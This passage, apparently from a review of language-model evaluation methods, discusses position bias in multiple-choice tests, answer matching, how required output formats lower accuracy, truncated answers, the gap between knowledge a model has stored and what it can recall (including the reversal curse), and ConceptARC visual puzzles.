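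Ok and colleagues tested 41 versions of open models on 12 benchmarks and found that more accurate models flipped much less (a correlation of −0.95). Flips were most common when a model's top two options had similar probabilities. Dividing each letter's probability by the model's general preference for that letter made its choices among the letters more even but removed almost no flips, while combining each option's probabilities from one order and its reverse removed about a third of them. In some cases, however, the model had settled on the same wrong option in every order.

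Reordering the answer options can raise a score. In *PageRecall* (2026), a system that answered multiple-choice questions about scientific papers chose D for 22 of 50 questions. A majority vote over three orders of the options raised its accuracy from 84% to 92%, a gain of only four questions, and the system still chose D 20 times.

Strong models are now much less sensitive to order. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the answer options on a law school admission test changed the result on 0.5 to 6.2% of questions for leading models such as GPT-5, and on 25 to 30% for small models. The changes went in both directions about equally, so order added noise but no consistent bias. Position bias can also go undetected when scores are very high. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a test of four commercial models in which it was detectable only at accuracies between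 roughly 60 and 95%. On MMLU-Pro, a hard exam benchmark with ten options per question, *ABCD* (2026) found that many models did best with the options in their published order and lost accuracy when the options were moved even slightly. It attributes this to positional bias, but models that had seen the published questions in training could behave the same way.

### Choosing between letters and option text

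Scoring the option text removes the need for symbol binding, but it can underrate strong models. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 base models with both letters and option text. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the eight weakest models were close to chance with letters but above chance with option text. Llama 3 70B, the strongest, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with option text. In a separate test during training, a 7-billion-parameter model stayed at chance on lettered exam questions until it had been trained on about 400 billion tokens, although its option-text scores were already informative.

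Developers had often published scores without making clear which method they used. Llama 3 8B scored 60.2% on ARC-Challenge in one place and 78.6% in another, mainly because the methods differed. OLMES, a standard for testing base models, therefore requires testers to use both methods with fixed prompts and keep the higher score. The same institute followed this rule in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), its report on a later model.

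The rule keeps an unfamiliar format from lowering weak models' scores and a poor scoring method from lowering strong models' scores. It has a small upward bias, because the higher of two noisy scores is more likely to have benefited from luck. The methods differ in more than format, because answering with a letter lets the model see all the options and rule some out. Text scoring considers each option alone, so it can't properly handle an option such as "none of the above".

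### Marking free answers

The options in a multiple-choice test can sometimes give the answer away even without the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing would score 10%, and 39% on the older four-option MMLU. On a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it scored 83%. A language model wrote many of the wrong options in MMLU-Pro, which may have made them easier to spot.

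These figures show that the clues exist, but not how often a model uses them when it can also read the question. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro. Rotating the options doesn't remove the clues, because they are in the wording. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), researchers moved the right answers to legal questions through all four positions, and the scores without the question changed by about two points at most.

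Testers can remove the clues by removing the options, but then they have to mark free answers. The simplest method is exact match, which accepts only answers identical to the key, usually after a program has standardised details such as capital letters. This works for many numbers and names but rejects correct paraphrases. Testers can also use a second model to judge whether the answer is right, but that model has to know the subject. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which the second model also receives the key and checks only whether the two answers mean the same thing.

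They compared these methods on hard competition mathematics, where a program can reliably check whether two expressions are equal. The table gives each method's chance-corrected agreement with that program, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 judging without the key | 0.72 |
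| Model under test judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Lettered multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Scoring the option text by probability | 0.07 |

A tiny model with the answer key marked answers better than a huge model without it. The low figure for multiple choice should be read with more care, because the standard was whether the model could produce the answer by itself. In 85% of the disagreements, multiple choice gave credit where the free answer was wrong. Those cases are errors if the tester wants to know what a model can produce, but someone testing whether a model has a concept could read some of them differently, since a model may recognise an answer it cannot recall.

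For questions answered in ordinary language, Chandak and colleagues had people mark 800 free answers to MMLU-Pro and to GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Recent matching models agreed with the human markers about as well as the markers agreed with each other. Several models ranked differently on free answers than on multiple choice. But many of the questions made sense only with their options, such as those that ask which of the following is true. Removing them cut the benchmarks by more than half and left a larger share of science and mathematics questions. The researchers also did not test whether a model could fool the matcher with vague or multiple answers.

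### Answers in a fixed format

Software that uses a model's answers often needs them in a fixed format such as JSON, which puts each piece of text in a labelled field. A developer can ask for the format in the prompt, or enforce it by blocking every token that would break its rules. Tam and colleagues tested whether requiring a format lowers accuracy. On grade-school maths problems, Claude 3 Haiku scored 86.5% in plain text and 87.0% when they asked for JSON without naming the fields. When the prompt specified the fields, its score fell to 23.4%. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 76.0% to 49.3%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash lost almost nothing.

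Field order can explain some of the drops in score. On the last-letter test, GPT-3.5 Turbo in the JSON setting always gave its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning could not help it reach the answer. But JSON raised scores on some classification tasks, perhaps because it limited the model to the permitted answers.

Tam and colleagues argued that unreadable output was not the main cause of the lower scores. On the last-letter test, Llama 3 8B scored 38 points lower in JSON than in plain text, but only 0.15% of its JSON answers were unreadable. On the maths problems, though, 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers and 23% of Llama's were unreadable, which may account for much of the drop there.

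Kurt objected that the prompts were unequal, in a reply published by .txt, a company that sells software for enforcing formats. One JSON prompt for the last-letter test said "You must use the tool" but did not name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields. Kurt rewrote the prompts, added an example in the right format and ran Llama 3 8B again. Enforced formats now scored slightly higher than free text on all three reasoning tests: 78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%. These margins are too small to show that enforcement helps, but they cast doubt on the large losses reported in the original study. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), a separate review, agreed that the study had major flaws but concluded that fixed formats can lower performance.

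Later experiments measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models with four formats on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and writing. All six open models lost accuracy on average in the reasoning tests. Asking for the format lowered their accuracy by 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three of the four commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy when they were only asked for the format.

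*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. Asking for JSON lowered scores by almost nothing, while enforcing it lowered them by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. Question difficulty may explain part of the disagreement, because this experiment used 200 grade-school maths problems and Lee and colleagues used harder material. The effect of enforcement also varies greatly between models. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics when they enforced XML. It had filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

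*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) shows that the effect of JSON depends on the difficulty of the problem. On grade-school problems, answering in JSON made no significant difference to any of four models. On the hardest competition problems in the MATH benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% and GPT-4o mini from 62.3% to 34.3%. Fan's JSON prompt was long and asked for several fields, so he also tested a prompt that asked for the same information in ordinary prose, and Haiku scored 80.7%. About 8 of its 36 lost points therefore came from the longer instructions and 28 from the format.

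Fan attributes the losses to models near the limit of their capacity being unable to reason and format at once. This explanation is incomplete, because Sonnet and Haiku were equally accurate without JSON. Much of Haiku's loss also came from answers that hit the length limit, which may be why Lee and colleagues, whose format had just two fields, found no loss for the same model. GPT-4o mini still lost accuracy when Fan allowed four times as many tokens and no answer was cut short. Even Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on a harder competition, though the difference was just seven problems out of 133.

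### Answering first and formatting afterwards

The usual remedy is to have the model answer in ordinary text, with no mention of a format, and then convert the answer in a second call. This significantly raised accuracy compared with formatting in a single step in 42 of the 72 combinations of model, task and format that Lee and colleagues tested, and lowered it in two. Fan's version, in which the model reasoned freely before writing the JSON, recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o mini's. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) achieves a similar separation in a single response by enforcing the format only after the model has written a trigger token.

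Thinking before the answer can work the same way. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, it raised accuracy more than the two-step method did on average, but it significantly lowered accuracy in 11 of the 72 combinations.

Conversion can change a score. Tam and colleagues found that it occasionally introduced errors with Llama 3 8B. In Lee and colleagues' work, OLMo 3.1 32B scored eight points higher on science questions after conversion than with its free answers. Either the marking program had missed some of the free answers, or the conversion had changed them. A tester can find out which by keeping both texts and checking whether they contain the same answer.

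### Answers that end too soon

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model may write, and a model that reaches the limit before it finishes its working gets the same zero as one that finishes with a wrong answer. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, recorded these cases separately. They gave 150 competition maths problems and 150 school science questions to three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models, with thinking switched off. They collected 2,550 outputs and, before marking any, noted whether each one had stopped by itself or hit the limit, whether it contained a final answer, and whether a program could read that answer.

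With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the maths outputs fell into these groups:

| Outcome | Qwen (450 outputs) | DeepSeek (300 outputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the limit with no final answer | 49 | 5 |
| Hit the limit after giving an answer | 1 | 0 |
| Stopped without a readable answer | 3 | 2 |
| Stopped with an answer marked wrong | 24 | 68 |
| Stopped with an answer marked right | 373 | 225 |

Qwen scored 83% and DeepSeek 75%, but they lost marks for different reasons. About two thirds of Qwen's failures contained no final answer, while nine in ten of DeepSeek's were readable answers that the program marked wrong. All the science outputs contained an answer. When Yang and Hou raised DeepSeek's token limit to 8,192, all five missing maths answers appeared, and the program marked three right. They did not repeat Qwen's maths test with the higher limit, so its 49 missing answers remain unexplained.

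The marking program had also made many mistakes. Three other language models reviewed 164 maths outputs from both limits that the program had not marked correct, and all three accepted 118 of them. With these corrections, DeepSeek moved from 7.9 points behind Qwen to 6.9 points ahead at the lower limit. Yang and Hou warn that the review covered 70 of DeepSeek's 75 failures at that limit but only 24 of Qwen's 77. But most of Qwen's other failures had no answer to review, and the four that might have had one could change its score by less than a point. A greater weakness is that no person checked the reviewers' verdicts.

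### Reporting format failures

Yang and Hou recommend publishing counts like those in the table along with the accuracy, and stating who or what marked the answers and which ones received a second check. Rerunning unfinished questions with a higher limit is safer than dropping the missing answers and reporting accuracy on the rest. Dropping them would give Qwen 94% and DeepSeek 77%, but models probably run out of space more often on hard problems, so those figures can be too high.

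Recording what each question requires of the answer also helps. In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) sort these output constraints into six types: the form of the answer, the range of permitted answers, the scoring rule, the strictness of the format, the exactness required, and whether the model must explain itself. They label each question with its constraints and, separately, with its subject, task and the operations needed to solve it. If a model fails mainly on questions with strict formats, whatever their subject, the tester should examine the outputs before concluding that the model lacks the knowledge.

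Li and colleagues used the classification to investigate a model whose score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, had fallen by 47% to 25.1 after further training. The model often gave the right answer but then kept writing, and its low score made it look as if it had lost much of its ability to reason. The training software had been ignoring the marker that ends a text, so the model was no longer learning when to stop. When the researchers corrected this and repeated the training on the same data, the score rose to 66.4, higher than before the further training.

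## Knowledge a model has but cannot recall

A model can also fail because it does not recall a fact it has stored. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. It may never have encoded, or stored, the fact that the band was Oasis. Or it may have encoded the fact and be able to say where Oasis first played, but be unable to recall the band's name when asked who first played at the Boardwalk. Recall is an auxiliary demand in a test of what a model has learned, because the model needs it to answer correctly even though the test is not meant to measure it.

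In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated encoding from recall using only models' answers. They could not use methods that read hidden knowledge from a model's internal states, because outsiders cannot see those states in the leading commercial models. They tested 13 models on WikiProfile, their benchmark of 2,150 facts with ten questions each.

### Defining encoding and knowledge by behaviour

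The facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, which developers very probably include in their training data. Each fact links a subject, which the paragraph mentions first, to an object, which it mentions later. In one example, the subject is the Scottish band Love and Money and the object is Bobby Paterson, the bassist who formed it with three former members of the band Friends Again. The ten questions are:

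| What they test | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 2 | The Wikipedia paragraph, cut off just before Paterson's name, or the same text followed by a question about the bassist |
| Recall, direct | 2 | Who formed Love and Money with the members of Friends Again? |
| Recall, reverse | 2 | Which band did Paterson form with them? |
| Recognition | 4 | The four recall questions, each with four options |

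Each model answered every question eight times, and a second model marked the answers. The grade of a question q leaves out answers that were only partly right or that the marker couldn't judge:

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A model encodes a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding questions. It knows the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four recall questions. The researchers measured encoding with thinking switched off, because a model that thinks might work out the answer from other facts. They measured knowledge both with and without thinking.

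The encoding questions resemble the text from which the model learned the fact, so they make recall as easy as possible. They might also make the answer easy to guess. The researchers used a model to screen out guessable answers, and Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model tested, encoded only 14% of the facts by this measure. The questions therefore don't give the answer away to every model, though a stronger model may be better at guessing.

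### The five knowledge profiles

Combining the two measures gives five profiles. The table describes each one for the Love and Money example and shows how common it was in three of the models:

| Profile | What the model does | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Names Paterson after the paragraph and answers all four recall questions without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
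| Recall with thinking | Names Paterson after the paragraph but needs thinking to answer all four | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Names Paterson after the paragraph but misses at least one of the four, even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Inference without encoding | Can't name Paterson after the paragraph but answers all four with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure | Can't name Paterson after the paragraph and misses at least one of the four, even with thinking | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |

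GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts. But without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro could not recall about 26% of all the facts despite encoding them, and for GPT-5 the figure was about 34%. Calderon and colleagues give the range for such models as 25–33% in one place and 26–34% in another. Most of the errors that remained with thinking were also failures of recall (over 70% for GPT-5.2).

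The definitions produce part of this gap. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds in one of two attempts, but as known only if it succeeds in all four. A model that passed each of the six questions 90% of the time, independently of the others, would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%, even though recall was no harder for it than completing a paragraph. This example exaggerates the effect, because real results for the same fact are not independent. But among the facts that GPT-5 encoded, it answered both direct questions for 83% and all four recall questions for only about 65%, so about half of its apparent recall problem comes from also requiring the reverse questions.

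Other choices mattered less. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts when the researchers raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99. At every threshold they tried, more than 10% of facts were known only with thinking. A second marking model agreed with the first on 98.2% of 4,160 answers, and rewording a question made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. The main limitation is that the facts come from the first paragraphs of Wikipedia pages and are fairly prominent. Models may encode far fewer facts from obscure documents.

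Calderon and colleagues also conclude that making a model larger mainly improves encoding. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But a model can only fail to recall facts it has encoded, and the larger models had encoded more. Larger Gemma models were also better at recall. The share of encoded facts that a model could recall with thinking rose from about 10% to 59%.

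Rare facts are harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and directly recalled 84.6% of those. For the least visited fifth, it encoded 94.5% and directly recalled 63.3% of those. The model stored fewer of the rare facts, but most of its errors on them were failures of recall. Researchers had usually attributed such errors to models not storing the facts.

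### The reversal curse

Errors on reverse questions have been a puzzle since *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) described them. GPT-4 could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Across 1,000 celebrities, it could name a parent 79% of the time, but given the parents it had named, it identified the child only 33% of the time. Base models had the same problem, though they had not been trained to avoid questions about private people, as GPT-4 may have been.

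For a cleaner test, the researchers invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" and trained GPT-3 on 30 rewordings of each, all with the name and description in the same order. The largest version gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions when training had put the description first, and for none when training had put the name first. Measuring probabilities directly didn't reveal the fact in the second case either, because the right name was no more probable after the description than a random one. Yet models easily reverse such a fact when it is in the prompt, so they can use the relation in both directions.

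Calderon and colleagues argue that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when they asked directly and 74% when they asked in reverse. When the models had four options to choose from, nine of the 13 did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well. The researchers reason that a model that recognises the right band among the options must have linked the band and the bassist in both directions.

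An earlier experiment suggests a different explanation for the success with options. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, trained six chat models on invented facts like those of Berglund and colleagues. They then gave the models each description and asked for the name, both as an open question and with four options:

| Order in training | Score on open questions | Score with four options |
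|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

Models that had learned the name first could pick it from a list but couldn't produce it. Models that had learned the description first produced the name easily, but did about as well as random guessing when picking it from a list.

Lin and colleagues attribute both results to models' tendency to start from names. When they told models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the fact usually began with a name, even if the question had supplied a description. A model that has learned "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" can start from each name in the list and recall what follows it. If it has only learned the fact with the description first, starting from the name doesn't help. One such model wrote that Xavier Pendleton, another of the options, had composed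 the work. Choosing the right option therefore shows that a model has stored the fact, but not that it has linked the name and the description in both directions.

Later work supports this more cautious reading. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models on many facts in both orders and on a few in one order only, then tested those few in reverse. With ordinary next-token training, accuracy was near 0%. When models were instead trained to fill in hidden parts of each sentence, accuracy on facts about fictional celebrities reached 45% for Gemma 3 4B and 86% for BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions. Accuracy fell to 0% if the training never hid the part that the reverse question asks for. Even in the successful models, the internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, as if the model had stored two separate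 facts. The models were small, and the analysis could have missed a more complicated link between the states.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also attributes the reversal curse to word order in training and rules out a failure to understand inverse relations as the cause. When training included both orders, accuracy was nearly identical in the two directions.

Whether a reverse error counts as a recall failure depends on the definition. In WikiProfile, a fact counts as encoded if the model can complete the paragraph in its original direction, so a model that fails only the reverse questions has a recall failure. But if models store each direction separately, the same model lacks the reverse entry, and no hint could elicit it directly. Either way, a tester who asks only the reverse question may wrongly conclude that the model never learned the fact.

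### How thinking helps recall

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues take this difference as evidence that thinking mainly helps models find stored facts. A model might also infer the answer, for example from the facts that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. But inference should also work for facts the model hasn't encoded, where thinking helped much less. The comparison is imperfect, because a model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

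Thinking might also only make answers more varied, so that some are right by luck. In that case, a model would more often give at least one right answer over repeated tries, but it would not become more consistent. The models trained to think did become more consistent. Gemma 3 models, which the researchers only told to reason step by step, found more right answers but gave them less reliably, so luck may explain much of their gain.

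Thinking helped most where recall without it was weakest. It raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, cutting the gap between them from 9 points to about 2. A thinking model can list possible bands and check what it remembers about each, much as Lin and colleagues' models did with the options, so it may not need a reverse link.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, examined why thinking helps with simple facts. Models that thought were more likely to find the right answer at least once in up to 100 attempts at each question. Thinking did not help more with questions that needed several steps than with simple ones, so breaking a problem into parts does not seem to be the main reason it helps.

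Thinking helps a model recall facts partly because it gives the model extra computation. Researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the phrase "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions, this raised accuracy from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%. On another set, it raised accuracy from 45.7% to 55.4%. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so switching into thinking mode does not explain the whole gain. The benefit on SimpleQA Verified peaked at about 2,000 tokens and then declined, and the repeated phrase never worked as well as real thinking.

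The other reason is that recalling related facts helps the model recall the answer. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model named the wrong man without thinking, but with thinking it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then took the facts from its thinking, removed any statement that gave the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking switched off. The model again named Birendra. When meaningless text of similar length replaced the facts, it named the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, lists of facts helped more than meaningless text. However, the filter removed only statements that linked the answer to the question, so the right name could still appear elsewhere in a list, which may explain some of the gain.

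Recalling false facts can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every fact the researchers could check in the model's thinking was correct, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Part of this gap exists because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

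*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared four reasoning models with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. It concluded that the models do not reason as well as they can by default when recalling knowledge, and that further training with rewards for correct answers can improve this reasoning. A model's score with thinking switched on is therefore still a lower limit on what it has stored.

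### Bringing out a word with its first letter

Xia and colleagues tested recall by giving models a small part of the missing answer. Their unilateralism example comes from a set of 2,406 dictionary definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese. They tested six Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models from 2024, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In 21 attempts, the models never produced an acceptable word for 15–29% of the English definitions and 57–72% of the Chinese ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen harder definitions for the Chinese set.

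They then gave each model the four-option test. They counted the right word as recognised if the model picked it in at least three of the four orders, and as unrecognised if the model picked it in one or none. Recognised words outnumbered unrecognised ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese.

A model that hasn't stored the word can still pass this test by choosing whichever option best fits the definition. To see how often this might happen, the researchers replaced the right word with a wrong one that fitted the definition fairly well. Models consistently chose the replacement for 28–41% of the definitions. They chose the right word 48–61 percentage points more often, so guessing from the definition probably explains some, but not most, of the successes.

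The main experiment had no options. After a model had failed all 21 attempts, the researchers asked again and added the word's first letter, or its first character in Chinese. A word that a model produces in 10% of attempts will still fail to appear in 20 attempts about 12% of the time, so some words would come out on a second try anyway. As a matched control, the researchers therefore repeated the original question 20 more times without a hint. They also tried a wrong letter or character. These are the percentages of failed words that the models then produced:

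| Condition | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without a hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The correct hint worked better than the retry for all six models in both languages. The wrong hint lowered production below the retry, which shows that the models needed more than a second prompt or just any hint. The retry is the fairer baseline because the wrong hint lowers production by leading models that follow it away from the right answer.

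Ambiguous definitions don't explain the result either. If several words fit a definition, the letter might only indicate which one the testers want. Three annotators checked the English definitions that models had failed on and confirmed that about half fitted only one word. On those, the correct letter still raised accuracy on the retry by 50.5 percentage points, almost the same as on the full set.

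Given the letter, models also produced 49% of the English words they had failed to recognise, compared with 63% of those they had recognised. Failing the four-option test was therefore poor evidence that a model did not know the word.

### Retrieving a word or searching for one

Xia and colleagues ran two more controls with four of the models to see whether the first letter helped them retrieve a word or only narrowed a search for one that fits. In one, they gave the models definitions of invented words, along with the first letter or character of each word. The models produced the invented word in none of 1,600 English cases and one of 1,596 Chinese cases, so they weren't building answers out of letters. But this result doesn't rule out a narrowed search, because the prompt asked for a real word and a search among real words would also miss the invented ones.

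In the other control, the researchers gave the models the first letter of a decoy, a real word that was not the right answer. The models produced the decoy for 14–21% of the English definitions and 11–29% of the Chinese ones. Under the same scoring, models given the right word's first letter produced that word 2.0 to 2.9 times as often in English, and 1.6 to 2.0 times as often in Chinese, as they produced the decoy when given its first letter. The decoys usually fitted the definitions less well than the right words did, so a search would also produce this difference.

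The most informative comparison used only decoys that fitted about as well as the right word. In English, the right word came out 61.8% of the time and the decoy 32.9%. A search based on fit alone should not favour the right word, so the English result supports retrieval. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from 44 definitions and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 8 to 48 points. In Chinese, the rates were almost equal, at 32.0% and 30.8%.

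The correct letter helped only a little more when few words began with it. It brought out 65% of English words in the third of cases where the fewest words shared the letter, and 56% in the third where the most did, typically about 2,800. The difference should have been much larger if the letter worked only by narrowing a search.

A search would still require the model to have stored the word and to judge that it fits the definition, so finding the word this way may be enough to show that the model has it. But it doesn't show that the model had linked the word to the definition before the hint.

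The Chinese results are weaker. A first character helped less than a first letter did in English, even though it reveals more of the word. In both languages, fewer words counted as recognised when the researchers made the test harder by offering three wrong options with meanings close to the definition and requiring the model to define the right word correctly. For the four models tested this way, the ratio of recognised to unrecognised words fell from 10.0 to 3.9 in English and from 4.3 to 1.66 in Chinese. When the researchers counted a word as unrecognised if it failed either requirement or had a mixed result, the ratio was 1.70 in English and 0.65 in Chinese, which means most of the Chinese words were unrecognised.

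One of the filters was unreliable. For Llama 3.1 8B in Chinese, the judge rejected 22% of the model's definitions for words the model could produce without help, so some of the decline reflects judging errors. The claim that most Chinese failures involve words the models know depends on these filters, but the figures for the first-character hint don't.

The hint also failed outside vocabulary. Xia and colleagues tried it on 300 questions about world capitals, chemical elements and products of two-digit numbers. The correct hint recovered 2.0% of the answers that models had recognised but not produced, and a wrong hint recovered 1.3%. The researchers say this is what should happen, because a model can calculate a product but has to remember a word. That explains the arithmetic, but a model also has to remember capitals and elements, and the pooled figure doesn't show how many of the failures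 were on those questions. We therefore can't assume that first letters, which helped with dictionary words, would also help with facts like those in WikiProfile.

### What models say about their own failures

Failures of recall would be easier to find if models could report them, as people can when a word is on the tip of their tongue. Xia and colleagues let models name a word, say that they knew it but couldn't retrieve it, or say that they didn't know it. If the second kind of report were informative, models would give it more often for words they could recognise than for words they couldn't.

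Models were about as likely to say they didn't know a word when they could recognise it as when they couldn't. The odds ratio was 1.06 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.50), where 1 means such reports are equally common in both cases. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, said it didn't know the word "unilateralism", although it could pick it from a list and produce it when given the letter u.

How often a model claimed to know a word depended mostly on its family. In a wider comparison of 14 models on the English definitions, Gemma 3 27B made the claim four times and Mistral 7B 1,468 times, although the number of failed words they could recognise differed much less, at 364 and 521. The rate also depended on how the researchers asked. When they asked in a new conversation, Llama 3.1 70B made the claim for only 10 of the 1,503 English definitions. When they first told it that its answer was wrong, it made the claim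 for 78% of the failed words it could recognise, but its reports were still uninformative.

In a new conversation, the model may also answer about a different word from the one intended. One model could produce "adventure" from its definition, but when the researchers asked only for the first letter, it gave E, for "escapade". Asking right after a rejected answer makes it clearer which word the question is about.

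Measurements of the model predicted or detected its failures better than its statements did. The variation among its 20 sampled answers was informative, as was the probability it gave to its answer being correct, but its confidence rating from 0 to 100 was nearly useless. Even the measurements didn't reliably separate recognised from unrecognised words. They may mostly reflect how hard a word is for any model, since the failure rate of the other five models predicted failure better than signals from the model's internal states did.

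Each of the six models failed to recognise only 18 to 41 English words, so the researchers could have missed a weak ability to report failures of recall. They also did not train the models to make such reports. For models like these, a tester still has to find failures of recall by changing the question.

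## Testing the same concept in text, images and other languages

Researchers can also keep a question the same and change its form. They can show a puzzle as a picture instead of a table of numbers, or accept an answer in English instead of Marathi. If a model succeeds in one form and fails in the other, it probably has the concept and fails because of an auxiliary demand of the harder form. In the earlier formula, c (the chance that the concept is present) stays the same and d (the chance of meeting the auxiliary demands) changes.

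But a table of numbers may contain patterns that the picture lacks, and a model could use them to pass the test without understanding the concept. A study of visual puzzles found both problems in the same models.

### Puzzles in numbers and in pictures

ConceptARC is a set of 480 puzzles on 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair contains several coloured shapes, and the intended rule is to remove the highest and lowest ones, whatever their size, shape or colour.

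*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on these puzzles. In the text version, each grid was a table of digits from 0 to 9, with one digit for each colour. In the image version, the models saw the colours but still had to write their answers in digits.

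A program checked whether every cell of each puzzle's output grid was right. The models also had to state their rule in words, and the researchers sorted these rules by hand. An intended rule captured the concept, an unintended rule fitted the examples but missed the concept, and an incorrect rule did not fit the examples.

With a medium amount of thinking and no tools, o3 produced the right grid for 77.1% of the puzzles in text and 5.6% in images. Gemini's score fell from 66.0% to 4.2% and Claude's from 60.2% to 5.2%. People scored 73% on the image version, using an editor to fill in their grids. Blind guessing almost never gets an entire grid right. If c was the same in both versions, o3's d was therefore about fourteen times as high with text as with images.

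The stated rules confirm that many of the failures on images were not failures to find the concept. By the researchers' counts, o3 stated the intended rule for about 30% of the image puzzles, more than five times as often as it produced the right grid. The difference remained when the models could run Python code, which let them analyse the pictures with software:

| Model, with tools | Right grid, text | Intended rule, text | Right grid, images | Intended rule, images |
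|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

Beger and colleagues found visual errors in 49% of o3's answers to image puzzles, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. The models often got the grid size wrong, put an object slightly out of place or wrote the wrong digit for a colour. A model can make these errors and still state a correct rule, such as "remove the top and bottom objects", but they make its output grid wrong because every cell must match.

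Images also made the rules harder to find. Claude stated the intended rule for 57% of the puzzles in text but only 14% in images. A model that misreads the example grids may miss the pattern, so a wrong rule on an image puzzle is also weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

### Right grids from unintended rules

In the text version, scoring only the grids made the models look better than they were. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, as did about 28% of Gemini's and 19% of Claude's, compared with about 7% of people's. Claude and o3 stated the intended rule equally often, although o3 produced many more correct grids.

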